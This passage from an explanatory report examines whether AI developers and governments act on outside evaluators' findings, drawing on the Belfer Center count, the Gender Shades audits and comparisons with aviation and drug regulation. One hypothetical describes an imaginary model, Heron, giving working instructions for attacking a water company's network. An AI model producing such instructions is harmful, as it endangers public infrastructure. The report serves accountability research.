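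Contributors can also attach the model's individual answers, which can explain why scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with the official records. The comparison revealed two problems that the average scores alone would not have shown. On one reasoning test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only blank answers, all scored zero, but in the rerun Pythia answered and got a few questions right. On another test, the official run and the rerun used different questions, even though both followed the same instructions.

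The coalition's Evaluation Cards website shows results from this database with warnings about missing information. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the basic settings are only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. The gaps matter more for agents, and every agent result lacked a description of the limits on the agent's work.

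The website has a plain-language view for officials and other non-specialists. It might state that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model, rather than list the missing fields. According to the EvalEval Coalition, a blank means "not reported", and the site does not rank models or certify them as safe. That limit is sensible because a developer could fill in every field for an easy test.

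The labels are limited too, because they depend on what contributors report, and "third party" means only that someone other than the developer ran the test. If the developer paid an evaluator and could veto its report, that evaluator could still get the same label as a university team with its own money and an ordinary account. To tell the two apart, readers need the original report to disclose who paid, what access the evaluator had and whether the developer could block publication.

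## Do companies and governments act on published findings?

Companies sometimes act on what outsiders find. The best evidence is that three companies improved their face-analysis software soon after researchers named them. Developers of the most advanced AI models have publicly tied a specific fix to an outside finding in only about one in seven serious cases. Governments have used some findings in their policies, but researchers who looked for binding action found only one example.

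### Counting the responses

That count comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on advanced AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in those reports, then narrowed the list.

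A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers had also decided in advance what made a risk significant. For each significant finding, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

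| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a qualifying company response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

Suppose a government institute reports that an imaginary model, Heron, gives working instructions for attacking a water company's network, and Heron's developer adds a filter. The response counts only if the developer announces that it added the filter because of the institute's report, and the filter is a serious enough measure for the danger. It doesn't count if the developer only mentions the filter in a list of improvements without referring to the institute. Nor does it count if the developer only replies that it takes safety seriously, because that isn't a specific measure.

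The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the full 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

### What the 86% leaves out

The 86% figure leaves out more than 900 of the 1,120 findings, so it does not mean that companies ignored 86% of everything outsiders told them. Safety frameworks mostly concern dangerous capabilities, so a study of racial stereotypes in a chatbot's answers would often have dropped out at the first stage.

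The count also leaves out fixes that companies don't announce. A developer may not want to tell attackers which weakness it has just fixed, or admit that its product was dangerous when that admission could be used in a lawsuit. It may also fix the problem in its next model without mentioning the old one. If companies had quietly dealt with 65 of the 154 unanswered findings, they would have acted on just over half of the total (25 + 65 = 90 of 179). Nobody outside the companies knows the real number, which could be far lower or higher than 65.

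There is some reason to think the true number is more than a handful. OpenAI writes that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models, and British and American government testers have seen developers fix problems before release. OpenAI is describing its own conduct, but the testers' experience points to a gap in the study's method. If a developer fixes a flaw before release, the evaluator may never publish it as an adverse finding, and the study would not count the fix. Companies also had little time to respond to the latest reports, which came out about three months before the study did.

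Counting announced fixes can also overstate the influence of outside findings. Heron's developer, for example, might have planned its filter long before the institute's report and credited the institute to look responsive. At most 25 findings could be miscounted this way, while up to 154 could be miscounted because companies fixed the problem silently. The share of serious problems that companies acted on is therefore probably higher than 14%, but the share they acted on because of an outside finding could be higher or lower.

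The Belfer Center authors conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify. This is a narrower claim than the headline number suggests, and their evidence supports it well. If a developer fixes a known flaw but nobody documents the fix, a hospital about to buy the model has little way of knowing whether the flaw is still there.

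### Testing the same products again

An outsider can detect an unannounced fix by repeating the original test. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study Buolamwini co-wrote on software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The *Gender Shades* researchers sent their study to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017 without the companies' names, then published it with the names in February 2018.

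In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions of the companies' systems. They also tested systems from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

| Company | Errors, darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors, darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors, everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
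| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Microsoft's product still misjudged 1.5% of the darker-skinned women in the test, or about four of roughly 270. IBM's still misjudged one in six. IBM released its new version after 66 days, and the other two companies took about 190 days.

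Several facts suggest that the study caused at least part of this. IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their updates. The researchers had not given any company the photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained on them, although they could have rebuilt much of the set from the published description. The largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, for whom the study had found the worst results. This last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because the products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and so had little room to improve there.

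The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is seriously limited because nobody had tested them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 60% that year, it would have fallen by almost 29 points without any public criticism, nearly as much as Face++'s did. The companies in the first study were also large and prominent, and may have been planning updates anyway. The comparison does show that the problem had not disappeared across the industry by August 2018. That makes it less likely that the three named companies improved only because everyone did, but it can't show how much of their improvement came from being named.

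Amazon's later record strengthens the case. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, after the second audit had named Amazon too. It used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities and compared the best and worst results among darker- and lighter-skinned men and women.

| Company | Gap in guessing gender | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|
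| Microsoft (audited on gender) | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon (audited on gender) | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai (never audited on gender) | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon's program identified gender poorly before anyone had named the company and well afterwards, as the first three companies' programs had. The 31.4% from 2018 and the half-point gap from 2019 are not directly comparable because the photographs were different. Each group contained only 20 celebrities, so a program that always misjudged one of them would lose 5 points. Clarifai's gap is still too large to be explained by one or two misjudged celebrities.

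Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the task that outsiders had tested in public, but they had gaps of about 29 points on age, which outsiders hadn't tested in public. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only what the auditors measured. Programs that check whether two photographs show the same person had problems too. In 2019 an American government test of 189 such programs found 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

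A company that announces a fix may overstate how well it worked. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the Gender Shades test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

### How a finding can force a change

Embarrassment is the quickest way to get findings acted on, and it can work even when the evidence is informal. In 2020 Twitter users posted photographs which seemed to show that the site's software favoured white faces over black ones when it cropped pictures for previews. The company responded on its blog and promised to change how it cropped images, according to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021). *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that Twitter removed the feature altogether. Removing a faulty product is simpler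 than repairing it, but it also takes the product away from people it served well.

Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once puts more pressure on each to improve, because if one company improves its product, the others don't want to be the last with a bad score. A finding that names no companies doesn't have this effect, and a finding about a single company has less of it.

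A company may also lose customers or upset its investors. X claimed in court that the Center for Countering Digital Hate's reports on hate speech had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. X was seeking damages, so it had reason to claim a large figure, but by suing over lost sales it conceded that its advertisers read the research. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police.

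In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to supply the police until there was a federal law. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* presents these withdrawals as a response to the research, but the timing suggests that the mass protests over racism in American policing also played a part. The companies acted more than two years after the study appeared, but within weeks of the start of the protests. Researchers had supplied evidence that campaigners could use, and it took the protests to make that evidence hard to ignore.

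Findings also reach lawmakers and regulators. As a senator, Kamala Harris cited Gender Shades in letters to three federal agencies about face recognition. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville were among the first American cities to restrict or ban the technology, but they did so during a campaign coordinated by civil-liberties groups, so the research was one of several influences. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, rates the impact of journalists' audits as high, based on the reviewers' judgement rather than measurement. The impact it describes includes new legislation and changes in company policy, and it singles out ProPublica's work on COMPAS for the academic research that followed.

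A finding can also lead to an official check that achieves little. New York City's enforcement department reviewed the hiring audits of 32 companies, using a list from academics and a civil-liberties group, and found one problem. The State Comptroller later found at least 17 potential violations in the same material.

*Everyday algorithm auditing* counts close to 700 lawsuits that tried to make the review site Yelp change the software that filters its reviews. Business owners suspected that the filter hid good reviews of companies that did not advertise on the site. The number of suits shows that this suspicion was widespread, but not that the filter was biased or that a court ordered Yelp to change it. An outside study can help a plaintiff show that a company knew, or could have known, about a danger, but the plaintiff still has to connect the danger to a particular injury.

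Insurers could push companies to improve AI products without any publicity. If a clinic wants cover for a medical chatbot, the insurer might read an outside evaluation, find that the chatbot misses emergencies, and charge more or refuse. The clinic would then have a financial reason to demand a better product. However, none of the cases described here involved an insurer, and the arrangement requires evaluations that predict actual claims, which benchmark scores seldom do.

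### Do evaluations make AI companies look safer than they are?

Some people who want governments to ban superintelligence regard outside evaluation as harmful. They argue that a company should have to prove its research is safe before continuing, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under the present system, the company may proceed unless someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Charities and taxpayers pay for much of this testing, and no one has to act on a bad result.

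The critics add that, in return, the company can name a respected evaluator as a partner, and the public may assume there is no problem if the evaluator raises no alarm. Evaluators also depend on the companies for access, and many have worked for them or know people who do. Curi reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has long funded research on AI risk.

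The industry's own documents support the point about credibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading developers, lists building confidence in safety claims among the uses of outside assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an arrangement in which evaluators would disclose which company they had reviewed, why and when, but publish no findings. The paper says this can give outsiders limited assurance and spares the company legal and reputational risk. But the disclosure could be the same whether the findings were good or terrible, so it gives readers almost no reason to be reassured.

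Evaluators reply that they have never promised what the critics say they promise. Their disclaimers are honest, but help only the people who read them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too new to certify that any system is safe. The institute argued that testing is still useful because it lets someone without a commercial interest check a company's claims, gives the company specific attacks to defend against and warns the government what is coming. According to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots.

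Defenders of evaluation have a better answer to the charge that it puts the burden of proof on the public. In most countries anyone may sell a new kind of product until a law restricts it, so the public already had that burden. People who want a law have to persuade legislators, and a demonstration that a model can break into a computer network is more persuasive than a general warning. A law that requires testing also needs people who know how to test. Illinois could hardly have ordered yearly audits of AI developers if nobody had ever tried to examine one.

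The Belfer Center found that forty findings had some influence on policy, which contradicts the idea that evaluations only serve the companies' public relations. But it counted only one binding action in more than three years, which is close to what the critics would have predicted. These figures are consistent with *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which concluded before most of these evaluations took place that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable, and that outside involvement will matter only if somebody designs the institutions around it.

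Audits can also give the false reassurance that the critics fear. Raji and colleagues found that several legislative proposals would have used audits such as Gender Shades as a condition for approving face-recognition products, and cautioned against it. Microsoft and Amazon would have passed such a test almost perfectly on the gender task in 2019. Lawmakers who took that result as proof of fairness would have approved products with a 29-point gap on age, and would have learned nothing about false matches in police searches.

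The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum partly answers the charge by asking for editorial control, published evidence and protection from retaliation. A favourable report carries more weight if the evaluators were free to publish a damning one. But the letter's conditions mostly concern the evaluator's side. Even if they were all met, a company could still release a model after an evaluator published an alarming report about it.

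### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI developers would respond more consistently under formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American laws on aviation, medicines and finance contain examples of some of these rules.

| Industry | What must happen after a finding | What happens otherwise |
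|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Department of Transportation must answer accident investigators' recommendations to it within 90 days, and give reasons if it refuses | The aviation regulator can order a repair, and an aircraft without it may not fly |
| Medicines | A manufacturer must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days. If the regulator asks for a new safety warning, the company has 30 days to propose one or object | The regulator can order the change and fine a company that refuses |
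| Finance | If managers fail to deal with a serious illegal act, the auditor tells the board, which must inform the regulator within one business day | The auditor must send its report to the regulator itself |

A developer that receives an alarming report from an outside evaluator generally has no duty to answer it. The closest parallel is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to answer their auditors' recommendations within one month.

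Aviation may be the easiest model to copy, because its accident investigators cannot compel anyone to act. They rely on their reputation and on the government's obligation to reply. An AI law could similarly give a developer 90 days to state whether it accepts a serious finding, and either what it has changed and when, or why it has decided to do nothing. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators send their full findings to both the company and a public oversight body, so that someone with authority knows which corrections to expect. The public would get a shorter statement with the overall result and its limits.

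Such a duty would also make a count like the Belfer Center's much easier to interpret, because a company that didn't respond would be in breach of the law. At present, a company that doesn't respond may have fixed the problem, disputed it or never read the report.

There are reasons to limit the duty. Many AI findings concern what a model could do under test conditions, whereas aviation investigators usually examine a crash that has already happened, and a drug's side effects appear in real patients. Experts may reasonably disagree about how dangerous such an AI finding is. Developers also can't write a considered reply to every user who posts an odd conversation. The law could therefore cover only significant risks reported by recognized evaluators, and allow confidential replies where a public one would help attackers. Restricting it to recognized evaluators would exclude some people who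 have found real problems, including the Twitter users.

A duty to respond doesn't guarantee a good response either. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the American regulator took less than two weeks to issue a public, specific and binding order for airlines to add emergency instructions to their flight manuals. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had changed the software. For an AI model, proper follow-up would mean that an outsider repeats the original test on the version customers use, then tries related tasks the developer has not seen, because the company may have fixed only the published failure.
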